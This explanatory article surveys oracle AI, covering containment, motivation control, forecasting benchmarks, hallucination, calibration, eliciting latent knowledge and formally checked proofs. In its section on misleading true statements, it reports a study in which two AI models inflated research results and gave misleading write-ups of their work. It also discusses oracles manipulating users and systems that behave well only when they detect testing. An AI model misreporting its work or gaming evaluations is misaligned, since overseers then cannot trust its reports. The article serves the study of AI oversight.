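# Oracle AI: question-answering systems and whether they can be contained

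## What is an oracle AI?

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an artificial intelligence system intended to affect the world only through its answers to questions. A person types a question, the system returns an answer, and the person decides what to do with it. The system does not send emails, place orders, run laboratory equipment or edit files. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion.

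The idea of an oracle AI grew out of worry about superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People usually picture such an AI as an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, usually over many steps and with tools. An agent may be misaligned, meaning it may pursue outcomes its developers and users did not intend, and a very capable misaligned agent could do a great deal of damage before anyone stopped it. An oracle seems to offer the knowledge without the danger. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) attributes this appeal to the fact that an oracle can influence the world only through its user. But users act on what they read, so an oracle's answers could still cause harm.

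### The older meaning of the word

Computer scientists used the word "oracle" before it was applied to AI. In computability theory, following Alan Turing's work of 1939, an oracle is an imaginary black box attached to an ordinary computer. The computer gives the box an instance of a problem, and the box returns the correct solution in a single step, even if no program can solve the problem in general. One such problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Theorists use oracles to work out what would follow if a particular problem could be solved in one step. An oracle's answers are correct by definition, so theorists don't have to consider whether it might be mistaken or dishonest.

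An oracle AI would be a physical machine that uses time and electricity, makes mistakes, and reaches its answers by an internal process that its makers may not understand. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, complained that the term already had a precise technical meaning and that borrowing it suggested a poor grasp of computer science. The complaint has some merit, because the name implies infallibility, which safety researchers cannot assume.

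Recent theory has brought the two meanings closer together. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) models AI-assisted work as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical idealization of a computer) that sends queries to an AI. A simple AI is a "stationary stochastic oracle": each query has a fixed probability distribution over responses, so repeating a query may produce different wording, but the odds stay the same. An "agentic oracle" can also pursue a goal on its own, use an environment of files, databases and web pages, or both. Pursuing a goal includes splitting up the task, checking partial results and revising its plan before it replies. Using an environment means reading it and perhaps changing it. The oracle's response then depends on the query, the current state of that environment and a hidden internal state that can persist between calls. If the internal state does not persist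 and everything outside the query is held fixed, an agentic oracle behaves like a stationary one.

A system that can write to a company's database is not an oracle in the safety sense, even if it ends by giving a reply. Wang's other case, a system that plans and pursues a goal internally but outputs only a reply, is harder to classify because it has the output of an oracle but works internally more like an agent. Wang also observes that a wrong response from a stationary oracle usually means only that the caller has to query it again, while a wrong action in an environment can make the goal permanently unreachable. This is true in the model, where the caller is a program that can try again, but a person who takes a drug or signs a treaty because of a bad answer may not get another chance to ask.

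### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with three other kinds of advanced AI. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, lists the four as oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. The differences are easiest to see if all four have the same job, such as curing a disease.

An oracle must be given the job as a question, such as "What would cure this disease?" It might return the structure of a molecule, instructions for making it and a plan for a clinical trial. Doctors and chemists then decide whether to believe the answer and whether to act on it. A genie carries out the command "Cure this disease" and then waits for the next command. It might order the chemicals, run the laboratory and arrange the trial. A sovereign acts in the world to pursue long-range objectives, without waiting for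 commands. If one of its objectives were human health, it might take up the disease unprompted, choose its own methods and then move on to the next disease. A tool is closer to ordinary software. A chemist could give it a protein and a library of compounds, and it would rank the compounds by how well they should bind to the protein, without having any aim related to the disease.

The first three types differ mainly in how much control people keep over what the AI does, while the tool differs in whether the system has goals at all. Grace calls these two dimensions oversight and goal-directedness, and notes that the types do not fit them perfectly. The oracle is hard to place because it could be a tool that happens to produce answers or a full agent that people have restricted to acting through answers. Arbital takes the second view and classifies oracles as a subtype of genie whose task is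 always to answer. People have long disagreed about whether a tool without goals could be intelligent enough to be worth consulting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that a system needs goals even to decide how to think.

According to Grace's summary of Bostrom, each type of AI could also more or less emulate the others. An oracle could supply the design for a genie, and a genie could be ordered to do nothing except answer questions. Bostrom therefore treats the types as different approaches to control, with much the same ultimate capability. He prefers an oracle to a genie for a practical reason. Locking a genie in a sealed building removes most of its usefulness, so anyone planning to do that might do better to ask an oracle for blueprints. Even so, he sees no obvious ranking of the types by safety. An oracle that works exactly as intended will still answer whoever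 controls it, and that person may misuse it.

The definition does not require general intelligence. Bostrom gives the pocket calculator as an example of a narrow oracle that is already superhuman. The concern is with general systems, which can answer questions about anything, including people.

### The 2012 paper

The usual definition of an oracle AI, a system whose only actions are its answers, comes from the subject's founding paper, *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They studied oracle AI because the general problem of giving a superintelligent system goals that are safe to pursue without limits had turned out harder than people expected. Making a system safe if it only answered questions looked like a smaller problem that might be solved sooner.

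The paper assumes that the oracle runs on hardware in one physical location, so that its operators know where it is and can switch it off. It also assumes that they can reset the oracle to an earlier state, and that its background knowledge sits in a store it can read but not alter. Resetting the system wipes whatever it has learned about its questioners or, in Wang's terms, removes the hidden state. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* explains that a reset after every question prevents the system from manipulating its users gradually over a long series of answers. The read-only store lets the system keep its knowledge of chemistry or history through a reset, without giving it a place to leave notes for its later self.

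Proposed precautions for an oracle AI include capability control, motivation control and checks, such as ways of measuring how accurate its answers are. Capability control limits what the oracle can do. It includes containment, often called boxing, which limits what an AI can reach, learn or send out, whatever its goals are. Examples are sealed rooms, missing network cables and a rule that the oracle may reply only "yes" or "no". Motivation control shapes the AI's goals so that it has no reason to cause harm. A designer might try, for example, to build a system whose only goal is to answer correctly. Containment is supposed to work even if the oracle is hostile, but it makes the oracle less useful. Motivation control would make a strong box unnecessary if it succeeded, but success is difficult to confirm from outside.

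Much of the paper discusses the weaknesses of these methods. One weakness is the people who question the oracle. An oracle that understands them could exploit their psychology through its replies alone, and physical confinement would not prevent this. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. LessWrong's summary says "probably" safer, which is slightly more confident than the original. The argument is entirely conceptual, and in 2012 there was no general question-answering system to test it on. Five years later, *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* still found very little work that translated the analysis into the terms of modern AI.

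*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) tries to narrow that gap by proposing chess as a simplified model of receiving advice from a much stronger mind and deciding whether and how to use it. Its oracle can influence the outside world only by sending messages of limited length over a carefully controlled channel. This restriction is meant to last only until people have verified that the AI's aims match theirs. Under that plan, the oracle is a stage on the way to a less restricted AI, and part of the danger lies in deciding when to lift the restriction.

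The definition of an oracle AI has shifted since 2012, when Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom defined it as a system that acts only through its answers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, describes oracles as systems whose answers may be far better than any human's but which have no goals of their own. A scheming system that can only output text meets the first definition but not the second. Genewein and colleagues also write that a language model answering questions in a world that persists from one question to the next is still an agent, one whose actions consist of text and which has less bandwidth and control than other agents. The 2012 definition is the safer starting point because engineers can inspect the channel through which a system answers, though it leaves open whether the system has goals of its own.

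### Predicting, answering and advising

"Answering questions" covers several activities, and some require far more from the machine than others. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, building on a draft by Daniel Dewey, published a taxonomy that LessWrong summarizes. He first separated oracles that are goal-directed agents from those that only compute outputs from inputs, and he did not call the second group AI. That usage has not lasted, and people now call a language model an AI without first settling whether it has goals. He also subdivided the second group, and that part of the taxonomy has held up better.

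A predictor takes a body of data and produces a probability distribution over possible future data. Given the medical literature to date, it might assign a 70% probability to a certain drug passing its next trial. A question-answerer gathers data about the world and computes an answer to a particular question, such as which of two drugs causes fewer strokes. An adviser answers a question about what people ought to do, such as whether the health service should pay for the drug.

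Giving advice is a larger step than answering factual questions because it requires values. Two people can agree on every fact about a drug, including its price and side effects, and still disagree about whether to fund it, because they weigh an old patient against a young one differently or would rather spend the money on schools. A machine that decides for them has to apply some set of values. In his taxonomy, Muehlhauser rates the adviser as "FAI-complete", meaning that building a safe one is as hard as building a Friendly AI, a system that fully shares human values. People who could build a Friendly AI would hardly need an oracle. He gives any goal-directed oracle the same rating, arguing that even a narrow channel of questions and answers would give it a deep influence on the world. The 2012 paper takes the more hopeful view that partial precautions might still provide some safety.

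An answer can easily become advice without anyone noticing. "Which treatment is best?" sounds like a factual question, but the answer depends on how one weighs a longer life against a more comfortable one. A question-answerer can stick to facts by reporting survival and pain separately and letting the patient choose. Predictors avoid this problem, but the taxonomy lists other dangers for them, including that a published prediction can influence the people who read it.

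### Forecasting the first oracle

Forecasters need a more precise definition of an oracle AI than philosophers do, because someone eventually has to rule on whether the predicted event has happened. In *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett (2020) asked how many months would pass between a "weak AGI", an early form of AI with broadly general abilities, and "the first superintelligent oracle". The question treats the oracle as a milestone with a date, distinct from superintelligence in general, which has its own Metaculus question.

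The 2012 definition concerns what a system is unable to do, so a weak chatbot with no tools is an oracle, while a brilliant agent with a bank account is not. The word "superintelligent" adds a requirement about the quality of the answers, which an outside judge can test most easily, by asking hard questions and marking the replies. It is much harder to test whether the system has aims of its own.

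Early in 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that the first superintelligent oracle would arrive 19.1 months after weak AGI. The middle half of the distribution ran from about 5 to about 98 months, and nearly 15% of it lay beyond thirty years. By late October 2025 the median was 22.4 months, compared with 32.8 for the first superintelligent AI of any kind. Different groups of forecasters answered the two questions, and the spread on each was very wide, so the ten-month difference deserves little weight. Haifisch's question *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* addressed the order more directly. The community forecast was 77% around the autumn of 2024, so most forecasters expected the oracle to come first.

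Much of the later argument about oracles depends on what counts as one. If a system only has to answer factual questions reliably, developers may build an oracle without intending to, and without any of the precautions proposed in 2012. People also disagree about what an oracle could do, since a system that only answers questions may still explain how to make a cure or a weapon, or make a prediction that moves a market. They also disagree about whether anyone can contain an oracle, because the one channel that must stay open leads to a human reader.

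## Does answering factual questions reliably make a system an oracle?

Answering factual questions reliably does not make a system an oracle under the 2012 definition, because that definition sets no standard for the answers. But people also use "oracle" more loosely to mean a machine whose answers they can depend on, and the Metaculus question about a "superintelligent oracle" is closer to this use. Whether any system meets the looser standard depends on what "reliably" means, since the word covers at least five properties and a system can have some without the others.

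Breadth is the range of questions a system can answer. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match actual frequencies; when a well-calibrated system gives events a 70% chance, they happen about 70% of the time. A system may also give answers that no expert or reference book could have supplied. A system is honest if it says what it internally represents as true. This differs from accuracy, because an honest system can be mistaken and a dishonest one can answer correctly for years while true answers serve its goals.

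| | Search engine | Chatbot | Weather model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth | Anything people have written about | Almost anything | Weather only |
| Accuracy | Depends on the pages it finds | High on common facts, lower on obscure ones | High for tomorrow, lower for next week |
| Calibration | Gives no probabilities | Often sounds sure when wrong | Good, after years of comparing forecasts with outcomes |
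| Beyond existing knowledge | No | Sometimes | Yes, every day |
| Honesty | Hardly applies | Uncertain | The forecast is the model's own estimate |

The weather model falls short of being an oracle only because it answers a narrow range of questions. Nobody knows tomorrow's rainfall, so each forecast tells people something new, and the screen shows the figure the model calculated. A search engine mostly points to other people's claims, but it makes its own when it writes a summary above the links. In May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for harmful false statements in its AI summaries, as Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*. The court reasoned that a summary is Google's "own statement" and not a search result.

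Chatbots are hard to classify because they try to answer any question, and a reader often can't tell from the answer whether the model learned it in training or made it up.

### Why models guess

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. In October 2026 it removed questions that had become too easy or had been public, and added new ones. The benchmark has separate scores for accuracy, which is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and hallucination rate, which is how often a model that does not know the answer guesses instead of saying so.

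A model can be highly accurate and still have a high hallucination rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second in accuracy in November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but its hallucination rate was 59%. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released with it, had a rate of 55%. Voss reports a rate of 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

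Astra's 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. At Astra's rate, the first would give wrong answers to about 24 of the remaining 40 and decline the other 16. At the rate reported for Gemini 4 Carbon, the second would give about two wrong answers and decline 38. So 28% of the first model's answers would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the second's, although both answer the same number of questions correctly.

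Language models guess because of how developers train and grade them. A model first learns to continue text plausibly, and an invented date can be as plausible as a real one. According to a 2025 OpenAI paper that Voss summarizes, later training makes the guessing worse because it rewards confident answers and gives no credit for accurately expressing uncertainty.

If a model is graded as in a school exam, with one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so it should guess every time. If the examiner deducts *c* points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). Guessing therefore raises the average score only above 50% confidence when the deduction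 is one point, and only above 90% when it is nine.

OpenAI's paper recommended that evaluators grade refusals along with answers, which Voss says is not yet standard practice. Artificial Analysis partly follows this recommendation. Its overall intelligence index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination, so a developer can still gain more in the index by improving a model's knowledge than by having it hold back when it might be wrong.

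Asking for sources does not solve the problem either. Voss cites an October 2026 comparison of AI platforms in which the sources cited by the three worst platforms were more likely to be wrong than the answers they were meant to support. Platforms that declined more questions hallucinated less. Models can also mislead by leaving things out. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a question-answering test in Artificial Analysis' coding index because it was more likely to omit key facts.

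### Measuring calibration

Penalties for wrong answers work only if a model can tell how likely it is to be right, and counting correct answers is not enough to test that. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog essay from July 2026, points out that a percentage of correct predictions means little unless one knows how hard the questions were, since anyone can score 100% on whether the sun will rise.

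The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe, as long as the forecast does not affect the outcome.

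Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and to look up the outcomes in January 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 (lower is better), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149, and the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. About 29% of the events happened. A forecaster who answered "29%" to every question would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.207, but the answers would have been useless for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Bosse and colleagues therefore report calibration separately from the ability to make that distinction, which they call refinement.

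Calibration is also slow to measure, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a 70% forecast was right. If a model gives 70% to each of 80 unrelated events, and 70% is exactly right every time, chance alone can still move the share that happen up or down by about ten percentage points. Eighty questions are therefore too few to reliably distinguish a true rate of 70% from one of 60%. Calibration is even harder to measure for rare events. If a model gives a 1% chance to each of 100 disasters and none happens, the model may be well calibrated, but the true chance could also be 0.1% or 2%.

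### Forecasting against the best humans

Forecasting is a useful test of whether a system can go beyond existing knowledge, because the system cannot have memorized an answer that nobody has written down yet. Two organizations compare AI systems with top human forecasters on questions whose outcomes are not yet known.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions come from templates that software fills in with real statistics, such as share prices or economic indicators. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off political or business events. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the institute published in July 2026, reports that the top system was from the company Cassi AI. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters,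 people with an outstanding record of predicting events. On market questions, it ranked above their median forecast. On dataset questions alone, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

The human side of this comparison is weak. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, and AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters and so has a stake in the result, collected further objections in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*: many questions favor whoever can look up the most data, and with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

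Metaculus's comparison is cleaner because humans and bots answer the same questions in the same months. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions that the bots also received, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus pooled the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another, then scored the teams head to head, with zero meaning equal performance. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

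*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had narrowed to −0.26 points a question by summer 2026. Chance could easily produce a difference that small (p = 0.935), but this does not show that there is no gap. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks the models are close, though he also works with an AI forecasting company.

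Matching the best humans does not show that a system knows things people don't. Much of the skill on ForecastBench's market questions may come from the current market price, which entrants can see and which already combines the opinions of many people. A system could score well by repeating it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examined 527 forecasters on the leaderboard as of August 11. Among those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of tests.

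The superforecasters' median did not clearly beat the market price either, so Dominus's test is hard. Failing it does not prove that a system copied the market, because a good forecaster will often agree with a good market. But the result leaves little evidence that AI systems predict political and business events better than informed people do collectively.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate forecasts can be and people are already close to that limit. If they are right, a system could far exceed human ability in other fields and still score only about as well as trained humans on ForecastBench. Mathematics gives clearer evidence that AI can produce new knowledge, since AI systems have solved important open problems and people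 can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

Answers to long-range questions are harder to judge. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes asking two AI forecasters for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same published evidence and made the same mistake, and nobody can score them until 2040. Asked about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, the two systems gave 1% and 2.2%. The essay's author, who supports such a treaty, admits to disregarding these forecasts because the question is probably not one of the kinds the systems are good at.

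### True statements that mislead

Accuracy tests compare an answer with the facts, so they can miss dishonesty when each statement is true but the answer as a whole gives a false impression. A study by the research group Epoch AI found this kind of dishonesty in reports that AI models wrote about their own work.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on it. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers accounted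 for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

The models' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Transcripts show that both recognized this would falsely inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail as new and useful, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", and a line-by-line fact-check might have passed most of their statements.

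Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether the models meant to cheat, were confused or were behaving incoherently. The models were also working as agents on a long task, under pressure to show a result, which gave them a stronger incentive to misreport than a chatbot has when someone asks for the capital of Peru. Still, the transcripts are useful because they let the researchers compare what a model had worked out with what it reported, while most users see only the report.

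### Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the general problem of getting a system to report what it has worked out internally when the people asking cannot check the answer. The problem arises even if nobody wants the system to deceive, because training it on human judgments rewards answers the judge believes, whether or not they are true.

Suppose developers train a system to answer questions about drug trials, and a panel of doctors marks its answers. The system has processed every patient record and detected that one drug damages the liver in a few patients. The pattern is too faint for the doctors to notice, and they believe the drug is safe. The system could get nearly full marks either by reporting what it has detected or by predicting what the doctors will believe and saying that. The two methods give the same answer whenever the doctors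 are right. They differ only in cases like the liver damage, where the doctors would mark the truthful answer wrong.

More marking by the same panel would not help, because on every question a system that pleases the doctors scores at least as well as one that tells the truth. Better judges would help, since doctors with more time, fuller records and good statistical software would miss fewer patterns, and pleasing them would then differ from telling the truth on fewer questions. But people most want an oracle for the questions that good judges can't settle, and the problem remains for those.

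Researchers could also try to read the system's conclusions directly from its internal calculations. They would have to find the internal pattern that stands for "this drug is harmful", but they could test a candidate pattern only on drugs whose effects they already knew. On those drugs, a pattern that stands for "doctors think this drug is harmful" would look much the same.

Predicting the panel requires a model of the doctors as well as a model of the drug, so plain reporting might be simpler and training might favor it. But a language model already has a detailed picture of what people believe, learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, so imitation may be easier for it than reporting.

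Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argued in a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin that developers train AI systems to please people when they should train them to be honest. In his view, a language model may represent the truth internally but answer as some persona would. Wiblin compared the alternative that Bengio wants to a weather model, which predicts the weather without preferring any outcome. But developers train weather models on measured rainfall rather than people's opinions of it, and no comparable measurement exists for most questions that people would bring to an oracle.

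### What a spot check can find

When people can't check every answer, checking a random sample works well for estimating how often a system makes ordinary mistakes. Bosse and colleagues did this with the AI agents that looked up the outcomes of their forecasting questions. A human expert checked 100 outcomes and found four errors, from which they estimated an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is above 4% because they began by assuming that every error rate was equally likely, which in effect adds one error and one correct answer to the sample.

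Suppose a system has given a million answers, and checkers pick 1,000 at random and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the checkers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. This is excellent for most uses, but it still allows up to about 3,000 errors in the million answers.

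Unintentional errors will probably be scattered across all sorts of questions, most of them unimportant, but a system that lies deliberately can choose which question to lie about. Suppose the system tells one lie in a million answers, to a government official asking whether a rival country is about to attack. The chance that the 1,000 checks include that answer is 0.1%. For an even chance of including it, people would have to check 500,000 answers. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. At that pace, one person would need more than fifty years of full-time work to check them.

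Checkers can improve on these odds by concentrating on the answers that would do the most damage if false. They should also wait until the system has answered before choosing which answers to check. Bengio warns that current systems are likely to detect when people are testing them, and a system that behaves well only in tests it recognizes will pass any number of them. Choosing afterward prevents the system from behaving well only on the answers that will be checked.

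Neither precaution helps if the checkers can't recognize a false answer. The doctors in the liver example could check every statement about the drug and approve all the false ones. Using other AI systems as checkers speeds up the work, but systems of the same kind may miss the same errors. Bosse and colleagues had three copies of an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro look up each outcome. The agents tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source, and on their own they would never have ruled that a question could not be settled. All five such rulings came from a different model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which acted as a tiebreaker. In the expert's sample of 100 questions, three could not be settled because the necessary data were unavailable, and the system caught only one of them even with the tiebreaker.

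### Reliable systems that are not oracles

The most accurate AI forecasters of 2026 differ from the 2012 idea of an oracle. They are usually a language model inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and may turn its answers into actions. GreeneiBot2, the bot that won the spring tournament at Metaculus, runs several research processes in parallel, searches the news and takes screenshots of web pages, then combines the results into a forecast. Cassi AI's system writes its own search queries. These systems are reliable partly because they gather information online. Reading a web page is a minor action, but a system that can send requests to the internet is no longer limited to answering its user.

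It takes little to turn a forecaster into a system that acts on its forecasts. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, one company founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Once a forecaster is connected to a trading account, it is no longer an oracle, even if its forecasts are just as accurate as before.

A record of correct answers is good evidence that a system will answer similar questions correctly, at least where people have been able to check. It is much weaker evidence that the system will be right about questions nobody can check, or that it reports what it has worked out. It doesn't show what else the system can reach. Engineers have to inspect the system's connections and permissions to find that out, and they can do so before it answers any questions.

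## What could people do with an oracle, for good or ill?

Suppose engineers have inspected an oracle's connections and found that it can only answer its user. Suppose also that it is honest and has no goals of its own. Both assumptions are generous, but they separate the question of what people could do with good answers from the question of what a hostile machine would do.

### Predictions and problems

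In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between two kinds of question, predictions and problems. When asking for a prediction, a person proposes a plan and the oracle describes its consequences, as in "What would happen to these patients if they took 20 milligrams of this drug a day?" When posing a problem, the person states a goal and the oracle comes up with the plan, as in "How can we shrink these tumors?"

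People can use a series of predictions to answer a problem question, even though problem questions look more powerful. A doctor who wants the best dose can ask what would happen at 10, 20 and 30 milligrams, then choose the dose with the best outcome. More generally, people who can list the possible plans and learn the consequences of each can pick the plan whose consequences they like best.

Asking about each plan on a long list would take too long, but people can ask about many plans at once. Suppose a chemist has a list of a billion molecules, at least one of which would shrink tumors. The chemist asks, "If we tested every molecule in the first half of the list, would any of them work?" The chemist keeps the first half if the answer is yes and the second half if it is no, so each answer halves the list. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, 30 answers are enough to find a molecule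 that works. The chemist now has a drug candidate, even though the oracle has only made predictions. Restricting an oracle to predictions, or to "yes" and "no", therefore slows people down but doesn't stop them from getting a plan, as long as it is somewhere on their list.

Predictions are still somewhat safer, because people write the list. An oracle asked for a way to shrink tumors may choose anything that fits the wording, including a poison that also kills the patient. The chemist can leave known poisons off the list. But a prediction covers only what the question mentions, so if the chemist asks only about tumors, 30 truthful answers could lead to a molecule that destroys the liver. The advantage disappears if software writes the list, asks the questions and carries out the winning plan, because the oracle is then part of an agent.

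### Answers that are hard to find but easy to check

It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. The person checking doesn't have to trust whoever found the numbers or know how they did it. Answers like this are the safest kind to take from an oracle, because a false one fails the check no matter how convincing it sounds.

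Answers that are easy to check also let people learn things they could not have worked out themselves. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper, recommends random spot checks, but assumes that people ask only questions they could solve themselves, given enough time. An oracle limited to such questions would do little more than save people time. People can drop that restriction if the answers are easy to check.

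Formal proofs are the clearest example. An ordinary mathematical proof is an argument that experts read and find convincing, but they sometimes miss mistakes. A formal proof breaks the argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this is meant to "remove expertise and persuasion from the picture". Lean is a widely used programming language for writing and checking such proofs.

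In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how waves focus. A wave can concentrate sharply at a point, but according to the conjecture this lasts only briefly. OpenAI's models found a proof on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, was ready the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Someone who distrusts OpenAI and its models can run the Lean checker to confirm that the proof holds.

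The checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, but people still have to confirm that the theorem means what they think it means. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives an example from the same announcement. OpenAI's models also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a certain logic problem takes exponential time to solve. The Lean proof covers an algorithm that is fast enough to refute the hypothesis, but not the slightly faster one described in the accompanying paper.

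Many AI proofs still have no formal version. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6 after giving its model about 4,000 open problems. They report that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. The model failed on about nine problems out of ten, but failures do little harm when people can recognize and discard them.

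Checking proofs used to be the laborious part, because people had to translate each one into formal code by hand. AI systems can now do much of this work. According to Quanta Magazine, a group of Anthropic's AI agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. People could therefore check an oracle that wrote its own formal proofs, provided they read the statement of each theorem carefully.

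A proof can be checked and still not help its readers understand the result. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher's response to another of the company's results, criticizes the write-up for spending pages on routine preparation and then introducing the crucial idea without comment. The researcher acknowledges that there is a Lean proof, "but that doesn't give me any understanding". If an oracle's users know only that a theorem is true, they may not see where else its main idea would work.

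### Would provable answers be enough?

An oracle that can only prove theorems might be very safe. People could make it safer still by having a program check each proof, report only whether it passed and then destroy it, so that nobody reads it. Arbital's editors accept that people might be able to build a system that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, but they "can't see how to use that capability to save the world".

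People might use a theorem-proving oracle to protect themselves against dangers such as a misaligned superintelligence that someone else builds. They would first need a precise mathematical statement whose truth would make them safer, and most of the difficulty lies in working out what to prove. The oracle would be far more useful if they also asked it to suggest theorems. But they would then depend on its judgment about how to design future AI systems, because a proof checker can't check whether they are proving the right thing.

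Mathematics does help with smaller dangers. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* points out that engineers already use theorem provers to verify critical software and computer hardware. A proof that a program has no flaw of a certain kind would protect a hospital or a power station from attacks that depend on such a flaw. More abstract results may also be useful. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October 6 results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them would find some. But neither use answers Arbital's objection, because neither would stop a misaligned superintelligence.

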